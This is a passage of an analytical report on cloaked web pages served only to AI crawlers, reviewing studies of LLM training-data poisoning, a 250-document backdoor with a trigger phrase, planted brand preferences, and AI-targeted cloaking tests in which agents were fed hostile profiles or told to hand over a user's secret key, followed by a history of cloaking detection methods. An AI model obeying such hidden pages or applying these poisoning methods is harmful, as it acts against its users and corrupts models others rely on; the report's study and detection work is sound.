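Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so large models looked safer. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

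The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The smallest normally got 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and the largest got 260 billion. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, meaning a model that behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger and then produces gibberish. They repeated each set-up three times and trained 72 models in all.

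The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the output became after the trigger. They took a rise of 50 on their scale to mean the text was noticeably degraded, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

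They got a similar result with a backdoor that made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. The largest model in the study is also small by commercial standards, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough for a leading company's model is an extrapolation.

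The 250 documents must also survive the filters. A seeder would have to get roughly 6,000 crawler-only pages into the crawl if they survived at the same rate as the comment pages of Graf and colleagues, or fewer than 300 if they survived at the same rate as the altered tarpit text. Even 6,000 pages is a tiny fraction of an archive of billions.

### Shifting what a model believes

Most seeders wouldn't want gibberish. Someone who wants models to recommend a product has to change how they answer ordinary questions, and the evidence that this can be done is more mixed.

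Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the company they praised, and recorded which sentence the model rated as more likely. A model with no preference would choose the favoured company about half the time.

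They repeated the test after instruction tuning, which trains the raw model on example conversations so that it answers like an assistant. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Planted share of training text | Shift in the raw model | Shift after instruction tuning |
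|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the models clearly picked up the planted preference, even at the lowest rate. Tuning removed most of it, and more from the larger models. After tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the planted favourite 53.6 per cent of the time at the lowest rate, against 51.3 per cent for the clean model, a difference that would probably be worth little to a seeder.

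The passages behind these figures imitated a chat, with labels for the user and the assistant, so a developer could easily filter them out. Passages without the labels affected the models about as strongly before tuning, but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards. A crawler-only article in ordinary prose would be more like the unlabelled passages, though the researchers planted only short questions and answers.

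These experiments also seem to fit the finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model, with 0.01 per cent planted text, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001 per cent, were trained on similar amounts of it, by calculation about 260,000 and 280,000 tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points before tuning. The researchers didn't set out to test this, and a single pair of models isn't much evidence.

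The 1.3-billion-parameter model at the lowest rate was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Those 250 documents produced a reliable backdoor, while the 520,000 tokens produced only a modest preference that mostly vanished. A likely reason is that a rare trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, whereas the training data contains many other texts about Boeing and Airbus that can dilute the planted preference.

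If that is right, crawler-only pages are most dangerous on subjects with little other text, such as a new product, an obscure person or a minor dispute. Languages with little text online are also exposed. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of text that passed the filters of CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, would make up about 0.001 per cent of its English text but 9.1 per cent of its text in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. An auditor with limited time might start with pages on these subjects or in these languages.

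Training text can also influence a model's general behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' scores on tests of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

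This is probably the closest experiment to what someone trying to seed behaviour would want, and its effect outlasted tuning better than the company preferences did. But Tice and colleagues controlled the whole training set and could add as much text as they liked. A seeder has to get each document through somebody else's crawl and filters, and the text has to compete with everything the web already contains about AI. The experiment makes it plausible that behaviour could be seeded at large scale, but it doesn't show how many crawler-only pages that would take.

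### Tests of cloaking on AI products

Two groups have tested cloaking on AI products. Both showed the cloaked page to a product while it was doing a task for a user, so neither test involved training.

SPLX, a company that sells AI security products, published *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* in October 2025, a few days after OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. The report describes two cases. In the first, SPLX made a website for Zerphina Quortane, an invented designer from Portland, Oregon. People saw an ordinary portfolio, but when the visitor's user agent belonged to an AI product, such as ChatGPT or Perplexity, the site sent a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed invented failures.

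According to SPLX, Atlas and other AI tools repeated the hostile profile, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged any inconsistency. An inconsistency would have been hard to detect, because each tool had received only one version of the page and there was probably no other information on the web about Quortane, who doesn't exist. A real person with a long public record would be a more demanding test.

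The second case was a hiring decision. SPLX wrote a job advertisement and five invented résumés, each on its own page, and asked Atlas to score the candidates out of 100. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor, but the fifth, for a candidate called Natalie Carter, showed AI visitors a more impressive résumé. Atlas ranked her first with 88, ahead of Jessica Morales with 78. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people could see, Carter scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates' scores were identical both times, so the change in her résumé seems to explain the result. However, SPLX doesn't report repeating the test, and it has an interest in finding such attacks because it sells protection against them.

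In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), who works at the software company JFrog, argued that a site could recognise AI agents by their browser fingerprints and show them a parallel version of the web that people never see. The hidden version could contain instructions that make an agent act against its own user, which is a different danger from giving it a false belief.

Zychlinski tried this on a small internal site that showed people a page of software documentation but showed agents a page that required a secret key from the user's computer to view the documentation. The attack succeeded against Cursor, a programming tool, with all three models he tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes the experiment in only a few lines, without giving the number of attempts or comparing the results with those of an agent that met the same requirement on a page open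 to everyone. The experiment can't show how often such an attack would work, and companies have since replaced all three models.

These results don't transfer to training. At answer time, the product opens a page because the user's question leads to it, and that page may be the only source for the answer, so one cloaked page can be enough to change it. In training, the same page would have to pass filters that these tests bypassed, and would then be one document among billions. The tests do show that some AI products used a page's content even though people saw a different page, and that SPLX's site could recognise those products by user agent alone.

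*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that AI search products from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another. After the page changed, answers could still reflect the old version for half an hour to a day or more. One visit to a cloaked page could therefore affect several people's answers, but the effect would fade after the site removed the cloaked text, unlike the influence of text that a model was trained on.

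### Tracing a model's behaviour to a cloaked page

None of these studies traces a trained model's behaviour to a cloaked page. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset by any method. The experiments on planted text since then have all used models that the researchers trained or tuned themselves.

In the closest case, a page reached a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues followed the output of three tools that people use against AI crawlers: two tarpits and a service called Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately faulty text and code. In Common Crawl they found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had mentioned on Reddit. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, which Common Crawl collected in early 2025, is now in FineWeb, a public dataset that developers use to train language models.

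That page shows that text generated for crawlers can reach a released training set, but a single page of tarpit output almost certainly didn't change any model. It also isn't a clear case of cloaking, because the tools' users had discussed the addresses openly, and a person who opened a tarpit page might well have received the same maze as a crawler. A seeder, by contrast, would keep the address quiet and write text that people could mistake for an ordinary article.

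To trace a model's behaviour to a cloaked page, an investigator would need the copy the developer trained on and evidence that people received something else at the time. The investigator would also have to show that the model would have behaved differently without the page. Researchers can do that with small models by training a second one on clean data, as Graf and colleagues did, but nobody outside the developer can do it with a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues could find the Nepenthes page only because Common Crawl and FineWeb are public.

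## Fetching the same page under different identities

Researchers studying search spam began running comparison crawls in the mid-2000s. They soon had to deal with legitimate pages that changed between fetches and with cloakers that could recognise an investigator.

### Why one pair of copies is not enough

*Cloaking and Redirection* (Wu and Davison, 2005) was the earliest study of cloaking known to Wang and colleagues when they reviewed the field six years later. Wu and Davison downloaded the same pages under two user agents, Googlebot's and Internet Explorer's. They decided against comparing just one copy from each, because news updates, printed times and rotating advertisements can make two copies of a page differ even without cloaking.

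To solve this, they measured how much a page varies when the visitor's identity stays the same. They fetched each page four times, as crawler, browser, crawler and browser again, and reduced each copy to a list of its distinct words. They counted the words that differed between the two crawler copies, then the words that differed between a crawler copy and a browser copy. A page became a candidate for cloaking only if the second count was larger. For example, if two crawler copies of a news page differ by 30 words and the browser copy differs from the crawler's by 35, the extra five are probably chance. If the browser copy differs by 300, the server is probably treating the two visitors differently.

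Wu and Davison first tried this on 250,000 pages, picked at random from a larger collection around the search results for 412 queries. The word count produced 23,475 candidates, which they divided into ten groups by the size of the excess, checking 30 pages from each by hand. With a threshold of 40 extra words, 58 per cent of the flagged pages treated crawlers and browsers differently, and the test found 67 per cent of the candidates that did. Counting links instead of words turned up fewer pages but was more accurate, with 73 per cent of pages correctly flagged at a threshold of five links. From the hand checks on words, they estimated that about 3 per cent of the 250,000 pages gave crawlers something different.

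The estimate is weaker because the researchers fetched the browser copies from a university address and the crawler copies over a commercial internet connection. A site that varied its pages by network would therefore have appeared to vary them by user agent. The researchers made every request from university machines for the second collection, which consisted of 47,170 pages that Google ranked in the top 200 for 257 popular searches.

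For these pages they used all four copies. They counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, plus those in both browser copies but neither crawler copy. A site that deliberately treats crawlers and browsers differently should send each its own version every time, whereas a rotating advertisement should eventually appear in both kinds of copy.

Random differences can still look deliberate. Wu and Davison give the example of a page that shows one of four pictures at random. If the crawler gets the same picture twice and the browser gets other pictures both times, that picture's file name looks like crawler-only text. If all four pictures are equally likely, this or the reverse would happen in about 23 per cent of cases. They therefore ignored pages with eight or fewer such words. Above that threshold, 90 per cent of the flagged pages were correct, judging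 by samples of ten pages per group, and the test found 88 per cent of the pages it should have. It flagged 4,083 pages, or about 9 per cent.

### Telling deceptive differences from the rest

Wu and Davison define syntactic cloaking as sending different content to crawlers and browsers for any reason. Semantic cloaking is the subset that has the effect of manipulating search rankings, which is much closer to what Google's policies forbid. The 9 per cent figure is for syntactic cloaking. They checked a random sample of 100 of the 4,083 pages and judged 33 to be semantic cloaking and 35 to be acceptable, but could not decide about the other 32.

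Some acceptable pages left advertisements out of the version sent to the crawler, and others left out session identifiers, codes in a page's links that a site uses to track a visitor. One clear offender sent only the crawler a long list of phrases such as "game cheats" and "role playing games". The undecided cases were often like a site that gives the crawler a full page but asks a browser to log in. The sample suggests that roughly 3 per cent of the popular pages in the whole collection were deceptive, or nearly 6 per cent if all the undecided pages are counted.

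Search engines could not pay people to make that judgement for the whole web, and fetching every page four times would have used a lot of resources. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) addressed both problems with a two-step method. The first step fetched each page once as a crawler and once as a browser, and kept the page only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words that the browser's copy lacked. The second step fetched another pair of copies for each remaining page and passed all four to a classifier trained to recognise semantic cloaking from pages the researchers had labelled by hand.

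The labelled set held 1,285 pages, of which 539 used semantic cloaking. The classifier used 162 features, such as the number of links in each copy and whether both copies used the same style sheet. Wu and Davison trained it on 60 per cent of the labelled pages and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with five different splits. On average, 93 per cent of the pages it flagged used semantic cloaking, and it found 85 per cent of the pages in the test set that did.

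They then ran the method on about 4.38 million addresses from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites. Only 364,993 pages, about 8 per cent, got through the first step, so the job took about 9.5 million fetches instead of the 17.5 million needed to fetch four copies of every page. The classifier marked 46,806 pages. After checking 400 candidates by hand and correcting for the errors they found, the researchers estimated that about 51,800 pages used semantic cloaking, slightly more than 1 per cent of the catalogue.

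The classifier's strongest clues are dated. Most concerned extra keywords in the response header, a block of technical information that a server sends before the page, because spammers in 2005 often put keywords there. A seeder would have little reason to do this, since developers train on the text they extract from the page. The three-word filter also relied on spammers being what Wu and Davison call ambitious and adding dozens of keywords, but changing one claim in an otherwise ordinary article might take fewer than four new words.

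A larger gap was that the researchers forged only the user agent. A cloaking site that checked for Google's real IP addresses would have treated all four visits as not coming from Google and gone undetected. Wu and Davison acknowledged this and described their count as a lower bound.

### Where cloaking pays

Cloaking takes effort, so it should be most common where visitors are most valuable. Two Microsoft researchers, Chellapilla and Chickering, tested this in their 2006 paper *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*. They took the 5,000 most popular queries of one month from the logs of MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time, and the 5,000 queries that had earned the most advertising revenue on a single day. Only 826 queries were on both lists. For each query they collected the top 200 results from Google, MSN Search and Ask.com, which gave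 them 1.49 million distinct URLs for the popular queries and 1.28 million for the lucrative ones.

Chellapilla and Chickering modified Wu and Davison's method to stop checking each page as early as possible. They fetched each page as Microsoft's crawler and as Internet Explorer, and if the two files were identical, they marked the page as not cloaked and fetched nothing more. This was the case for 70 to 75 per cent of the addresses. For the rest, they compared the plain text, fetched more copies where necessary, and calculated a score from how often each word appeared in each copy.

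Wang and colleagues report that Chellapilla and Chickering put cloaking at 10 per cent of results for lucrative queries and 6 per cent for popular ones. Chellapilla and Chickering found that over 98.5 per cent of the cloaked pages for lucrative queries were spam, against 73.1 per cent for popular queries. If the two sets of figures cover the same pages, cloaked spam made up nearly 10 per cent of the lucrative results and a little over 4 per cent of the popular ones. Results for the worst 2 per cent of queries were ten times as likely to be cloaked as results for the other 98 per cent.

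A random sample of the web would give a poor picture of cloaking to someone who can check only a limited number of pages, because most cloaking could be in a few profitable areas that the sample barely covers.

### Pages that appear only after a click

By 2006 some spammers had turned to referrer cloaking, which showed the spam page only to people who had clicked a search result. Anyone who typed or pasted the address, as a spam investigator or the site's owner would, saw a harmless page.

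*Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006), a Microsoft Research report, describes what those visitors saw. Some pages showed a "page not found" message or claimed that they had already been deleted for abuse. Others redirected the visitor to a respectable site such as google.com or stayed on an empty blog page. Some sent investigators to a fake spam-reporting site that asked for their names and email addresses.

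A test that uses only a browser's user agent would miss all of these pages, because the browser copy is harmless too. Giving a search engine's address as the referring page fooled sites that checked it on the server. Some spammers responded by checking that address with a script in the visitor's browser, where a crude forgery doesn't appear. Some also treated visitors as investigators if they arrived from the special searches that investigators use to list all of a site's pages.

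Wang and Ma used a single method instead of handling each trick separately. Their scanner guessed from a page's address which search terms the spammer was targeting, and ran that search on Microsoft's search engine. It then added a link to the suspect page to the results and clicked on it. Because the visit really came from a search page, it passed both kinds of check as a customer's visit would. The scanner then visited the same address directly and compared the other sites that the two visits led to.

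Wang and Ma argued that honest sites have no reason to send searchers and direct visitors to different places, so a difference was nearly always a sign of spam. The exceptions were sites that rotated their advertisements or destinations, and connections that failed during one of the scans. The researchers dealt with these by comparing only the final destination, repeating the scan and dropping any page with inconsistent results.

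One test used 736 pages that human reviewers had identified as spam in a major search engine's top ten results. The scanner flagged 53, the repeat scan removed two, and a manual check found that one of the remaining 51 was a mistake. This is an error rate of 2 per cent, but the collection was all spam. An ordinary collection would contain far fewer cloaked pages, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the pages flagged.

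The scanner was more productive when it started from a page known to be cloaked. Wang and Ma looked up the other domains at neighbouring IP addresses and scanned a sample of pages from each. In five such searches, between 33 and 99 per cent of the pages were cloaked. Altogether they found 11,973 cloaked URLs that led to 241 hidden sites. One confirmed case is therefore a good reason to check other sites at neighbouring IP addresses.

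Some of the hidden pages were dangerous. On 13 October 2006, the top Yahoo result for "mandeville chevrolet" installed malware on vulnerable computers, but only if the visitor came from a search engine. A security scanner that opened the address directly would have found nothing wrong.

### How Dagger worked

Wang and colleagues built a system called Dagger to track how cloaking changed over time. It collected and checked thousands of pages every few hours. From 1 March to 1 August 2011, it gathered more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing.

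The researchers used two sorts of search terms. Trending terms came from lists of popular searches and Twitter topics, and Dagger looked them up every four hours. The 230 pharmacy terms, such as "viagra 50mg canada", came from an online drug seller and Google's suggested searches, and Dagger looked them up once a day. For every term, it took the first 100 results and dropped those from sites the researchers already trusted.

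Dagger then visited each address three times:

- as a person using Internet Explorer on Windows who had clicked the search result
- as Googlebot, by user agent
- as a person using a browser who had not come from a search engine, which is how a site's owner would usually arrive

The first two visits were enough to detect cloaking, and the third helped to show what the site was checking. If a browser got the same page with or without a search click, the site was checking only the user agent. This was the case for about 35 per cent of the cloaked results. Most of those sites were not malicious, though many used forbidden ranking tricks. Sites that also checked the referring page were nearly always malicious.

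After discarding the 4 per cent of addresses that returned an error, Dagger compared the searcher's copy of each page with the crawler's copy using three filters. It counted a page as cloaked only if the copies failed to match at every filter.

The first filter used shingling, which breaks a text into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number. With pieces of three words, "the museum opens at ten daily" becomes "the museum opens", "museum opens at", "opens at ten" and "at ten daily". Changing "ten" to "nine" alters two of the four pieces. Moving a whole paragraph elsewhere on a page alters only the few pieces at its edges. If the two copies differed in at most 10 per cent of their pieces, Dagger treated them as the same page. This filter removed nearly 90 per cent of addresses.

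The second filter used the snippet, the short extract that a search engine prints under a result. The snippet comes from the copy of the page that the search engine's own crawler received, so Dagger could learn about that copy without having one of the search engine's addresses. It looked for each fragment of the snippet in the page that the searcher received, and calculated the share of the snippet's words that belonged to missing fragments. The score ran from 0, when every fragment was present, to 1, when none was. Dagger kept only pages that scored above 0.33, which removed 56 per cent of the remaining candidates. The paper describes 0.33 as meaning that most of the content differs, but by its own formula a third of the snippet's words are missing.

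The last filter compared the layout of the two copies. A blog's text may change every day, but its arrangement of headings, lists and tables usually stays the same. Dagger stripped out everything except the tags that define this layout. It then added the share of tags with no match anywhere in the other copy to the share with no match at the same level of nesting. The total could range from 0 to 2, with a cut-off of 0.66. Most cloaked pages scored above 1.

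The order of the filters kept the work manageable, since only about 100 of every 1,000 pages fetched without error would reach the snippet check and about 44 the layout check. The researchers chose the thresholds by experiment to catch spammers who swapped one page for a completely different one. A 60-word paragraph added to a 1,000-word article would change only about 6 per cent of the pieces, so the first filter would discard the page as a near-duplicate.

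Dagger did not run scripts either, so it would have missed a difference that arose only in the visitor's browser, as bmw.de's apparently did. It could still detect when a server sent searchers a short file containing a redirect and sent the crawler an article.

### What Dagger found

Cloaking was several times more common in pharmacy searches than in trending ones.

| | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
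| Pharmacy results cloaked, on average | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Trending results cloaked, on average to 4 May | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Cloaked trending results gone from the top 100 within two days | 45% | 25% | Not reported |
| Cloaked pharmacy results gone from the top 100 within two days | 30% | 10% | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how much time spammers have. Drug names stay the same for years, so a spammer can keep working on a page's ranking, while a celebrity's name may be popular for only a day. Cloaking in Google's results for trending searches peaked at 2.2 per cent (2,094 of 95,974) on 12 April 2011. Rates varied widely between search terms. On average, 61 per cent of Google's results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7 per cent for the median pharmacy term. The large groups of interlinked spam pages that the researchers followed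 on Google and Yahoo never appeared on Bing, which suggests that spammers weren't targeting it. Its low figures therefore don't necessarily mean that it was better at detecting cloaking.

To find out how often Dagger was wrong, the researchers opened a sample of the results it had flagged. On Google, 29 of 317 (9.1 per cent) were harmless, and on Yahoo, 9 of 75 (12 per cent) were. In all of these cases the site had sent different content to the two visitors, for example because it asked people to log in. These errors arose because Dagger's filters didn't measure intent.

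The rate of missed cases is less certain. The researchers browsed collections of results by hand and say that Dagger caught most of the cloaked redirects they saw, missing only a handful where the site used advanced checks on the browser. They don't give a percentage.

Dagger also repeated its searches to measure how long the cloaked results survived. For trending terms on Google, nearly 40 per cent had left the top 100 within a day, compared with 20 per cent of all results. Over the next six days another 25 per cent disappeared, compared with 15 per cent of all results. Pharmacy results lasted longer. The researchers can't tell how many of the missing pages Google had detected, because a page may also drop out when its ranking tricks stop working.

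Cloaked pages lasted longer than their search rankings. More than 80 per cent were still cloaking a week after Dagger first found them. Spammers had no reason to stop, and the owner of a hacked site would notice the cloaking only by visiting the site through a search result. An investigator in 2011 therefore had several days to return to many of these pages and collect more copies.

### Why Dagger could catch sites that checked for Google's addresses

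Dagger posed as Googlebot from an address that wasn't Google's, so a site could recognize it as fake, but the researchers relied on the fact that a scam still has to be shown to people. They considered a site that shows a keyword page to Google, a scam to searchers, and perhaps a harmless page to anyone suspicious.

When Dagger arrives as a searcher, the site has to show it the scam, since refusing visitors who look like customers would cost the scammer money. When Dagger arrives again under Googlebot's name from the wrong address, the site has three possible responses:

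- It can send the keyword page that it sends to the real Googlebot. Dagger then has the keyword page and the scam, and sees that they differ.
- It can send the harmless page, as the site in the Frankel example did. Dagger never sees the keyword page, but the harmless page also differs from the scam.
- It can send the scam. The two copies then match, and Dagger finds nothing.

Showing the scam to a crawler that falsely claims to be Googlebot would defeat the comparison. Wang and colleagues thought cloakers would avoid this because security companies also send crawlers under Googlebot's name and would then see the scam, as might the owner of a hacked site. This argument depends on what spammers would risk, so it needed a test.

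The Dagger researchers took 20,000 cloaked addresses from trending searches and fetched each one a fourth time through Google Translate. The translation service fetches pages itself, so these requests came from Google's network and passed a reverse DNS check. More than half of the sites used such a check, and Dagger had detected all of them. But the researchers seem to have drawn the sample from pages that Dagger had already flagged, in which case it could not have included any that Dagger had missed. The test does show that checking for Google's address was common in 2011 and that many sites that did this were still detectable.

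The argument also depends on the site treating Dagger as a customer. If a cloaker's blocklist had included the researchers' addresses, as a later one included those of universities and security companies, both visits would have returned the harmless page. The approach also requires a cloaker who wants something from human visitors, and a seeder may not.

### Comparing from the user's side

Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) argued in *Cloaker Catcher* that a central server can't reliably obtain either the crawler's copy of a page or the user's copy, however it disguises itself. It lacks a search engine's address for the crawler's copy, and cloakers may have its own address on a blocklist when it poses as a user. The researchers also wanted to check search advertisements. Earlier systems clicked on results as a customer would, but every click on an advertisement costs the advertiser money, sometimes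 more than $100, so an automated checker would be committing click fraud.

Cloaker Catcher gets the visitor's copy of a page from real users. A browser extension examines each page a user opens from a search result or an advertisement, so the request comes from the user's own IP address after a genuine click. A server fetches the crawler's copy through Google Translate, as Dagger's researchers had done in their test. The cloaker has to show the scam to the user and the harmless page to Google's network, so the system receives both.

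Sending users' pages to the server would have exposed names, emails and card numbers. Instead, the server sends the extension a compact summary of the crawler's copies, and the comparison happens on the user's computer. The extension still tells the server which address the user is visiting. Duan and colleagues say that asking about addresses in batches could hide this, but they didn't implement it.

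The summary uses simhash, a technique that turns a page into a string of 64 bits (ones and zeros). The program lists the page's words, pairs of words and triples of words, and converts each item into a 64-bit string. It keeps a running total for each of the 64 positions, adding when an item has a one there and subtracting when it has a zero. At the end, positive totals become ones and the others become zeros. Pages that share most of their words get similar strings, so the number of positions at which two strings differ estimates how different the pages are. Two copies of an unchanged page differ at no positions, and two unrelated pages differ at about 32. The system makes a second string from the page's layout tags.

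The server fetches the crawler's copy several times and groups the resulting strings to learn how much the page normally varies. This is a more compact form of Wu and Davison's idea of repeated crawler copies. If the user's copy falls well outside the normal range, the extension treats the page as cloaked.

Duan and colleagues report that the system detected 97.1 per cent of cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of uncloaked ones. How far its warnings can be trusted depends on how common cloaking is. If 1 per cent of 10,000 pages are cloaked, the system would catch about 97 and raise about 30 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of its warnings would be wrong. If only 0.1 per cent are cloaked, it would catch about 10 and still raise about 30 false alarms.

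They also used it to measure cloaking on Google, which was more common among ordinary results than among advertisements. Most of the cloaked advertisements hid illicit services. One advertised essay writing for students, which Google doesn't allow.

Cloaker Catcher uses the crawler's copy as the trusted version and checks the user's copy against it. It also gets the crawler's copy through Google Translate, which works only for sites that can't tell Google Translate from Googlebot. A site that planted text for GPTBot would send Google Translate its ordinary page, and the two copies would match. The extension is a better model for collecting the page that people see, since a volunteer's browser can fetch that page without any disguise.

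### What search engines have said about their own checks

Search engines have disclosed little about whether they visit sites in disguise themselves. Google's spam policies don't explain how its automated systems and reviewers obtain the page that people see. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they had little insight into the methods search engines used.

Microsoft gives the fullest company account among these studies. Wang and Ma state that they used their scanner to defend a major search engine against cloaked spam, and they describe how it posed as a searcher. Their report covers investigations in autumn 2006 and doesn't show that Microsoft made such visits part of its routine crawling. The Google-led team that took apart the cloaking packages also published a detection system that visits each page under 11 identities, but their paper doesn't show that Google uses it routinely.

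A June 2005 patent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Google, names Marc Najork as inventor. It describes a browser toolbar that sends the search engine a signature of each page a user sees. The search engine then compares the signature with its crawler's copy of the page. Wu and Davison pointed out that this scheme might confuse cloaked pages with pages that change often. Wang and colleagues had seen no evidence that anyone used it.

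Outside researchers have inferred the rest. Cloaked results left Google's top 100 faster than other results, which suggests that Google was catching some of them. Wang and colleagues also counted how many trending search results had been labelled harmful by Google Safe Browsing, the company's warning system for dangerous sites. The number was nearly two and a half times as large after a day and almost five times after a week. Some of those sites were cloaked, so they took this as a sign of how quickly Google could detect cloaking.

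They also reasoned that to reliably catch sites that check addresses, a search engine would have to visit from new addresses that nobody connected with it. Even those would not stay secret for long, because the search engine has to act on what it finds. A spammer with many sites could look through the logs of the ones that vanished from the results, see which unfamiliar addresses had visited all of them, and add those addresses to the list.

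## Comparing the copies

An auditor who has two or more copies of a page has to decide whether they differ more than copies of an honest page would. The fullest published design for this is the detection system that Invernizzi and colleagues built after taking apart the ten cloaking packages. Dagger used cut-offs chosen by experiment, whereas Invernizzi and colleagues trained a program on thousands of labelled pages to learn how large a difference has to be before it suggests cloaking. They wanted it to ignore differences caused by phone layouts, regional versions and personalisation, such as those between the desktop and mobile versions of cnn.com.

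### Eleven visitors, three visits each

The system fetched every page as 11 different visitors. The first three in the table used Googlebot's user agent and the other eight used Chrome's. The simple fetcher followed ordinary redirects but ran no scripts.

| Visitor | Software | Network | Comes from a Google search | Clicks on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Googlebot | Simple fetcher | Google | No | No |
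| Desktop Googlebot | Chrome | Google | No | Yes |
| Phone Googlebot | Chrome for Android | Google | No | Yes |
| Basic cloud, direct | Simple fetcher | Cloud data centre | No | No |
| Basic cloud, from search | Simple fetcher | Cloud data centre | Yes | No |
| Desktop cloud, direct | Chrome | Cloud data centre | No | Yes |
| Desktop cloud, from search | Chrome | Cloud data centre | Yes | Yes |
| Phone cloud, direct | Chrome for Android | Cloud data centre | No | Yes |
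| Phone cloud, from search | Chrome for Android | Cloud data centre | Yes | Yes |
| Desktop user | Chrome | Home connection | Yes | Yes |
| Mobile user | Chrome for Android | AT&T or Verizon | Yes | Yes |

Each group covers some of the cloaking packages' checks. The Googlebot visitors came from Google's own network, under an agreement for the project, so they passed address and host-name checks that Dagger's imitation Googlebot would have failed. The home connections belonged to the researchers. To arrive from a search, the system clicked a link that it had added to a Google search page, much as Wang and Ma's scanner had done on Microsoft's search engine. The link included search terms. For search results, these were the three most common words in the copy the basic Googlebot had received. On the landing page, the system waited a few seconds and clicked the largest element, in case the site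 showed its real content only after a click.

Each visitor fetched each page three times, with its cookies cleared between fetches. This made 33 copies per address and more than seven million fetches in the whole study. The system saved the HTML and a screenshot from each fetch. It then compared every pair of visitors, using the copy from each that had produced the most network activity.

### Simhash and Hamming distance

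The first measure compares the text on the page using simhash, which Cloaker Catcher later used to summarise pages in 64 bits. Here, the system first removes spaces and punctuation, then builds the summary from overlapping four-character pieces instead of words. It calculates one simhash from the visible text and another from the whole HTML file.

An 8-bit version is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the crawler's copy of a page reads "Opens at ten" and the visitor's copy reads "Opens at two". Without spaces and capitals these are "opensatten" and "opensattwo". Each has seven overlapping four-letter pieces, and five of the pieces are the same. A real system would use a fixed hash function to turn each piece into bits, but the bits here are invented.

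| Piece | Found in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| open | Both copies | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| pens | Both copies | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 |
| ensa | Both copies | 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| nsat | Both copies | 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| satt | Both copies | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| atte | "Opens at ten" | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| tten | "Opens at ten" | 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| attw | "Opens at two" | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| ttwo | "Opens at two" | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 |

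The program then totals each position as Cloaker Catcher does. In the first position, four of the seven pieces of "Opens at ten" have a 1 and three have a 0, so the total is +1 and the simhash has a 1 there.

| Copy | Totals for the eight positions | Simhash |
|---|---|---|
| "Opens at ten" | +1, −1, +3, +1, −3, −1, +3, −1 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| "Opens at two" | −1, −1, +5, +1, −1, −5, +1, +1 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 |

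The two results differ in the first and last positions. Their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ, is therefore 2 out of a possible 8.

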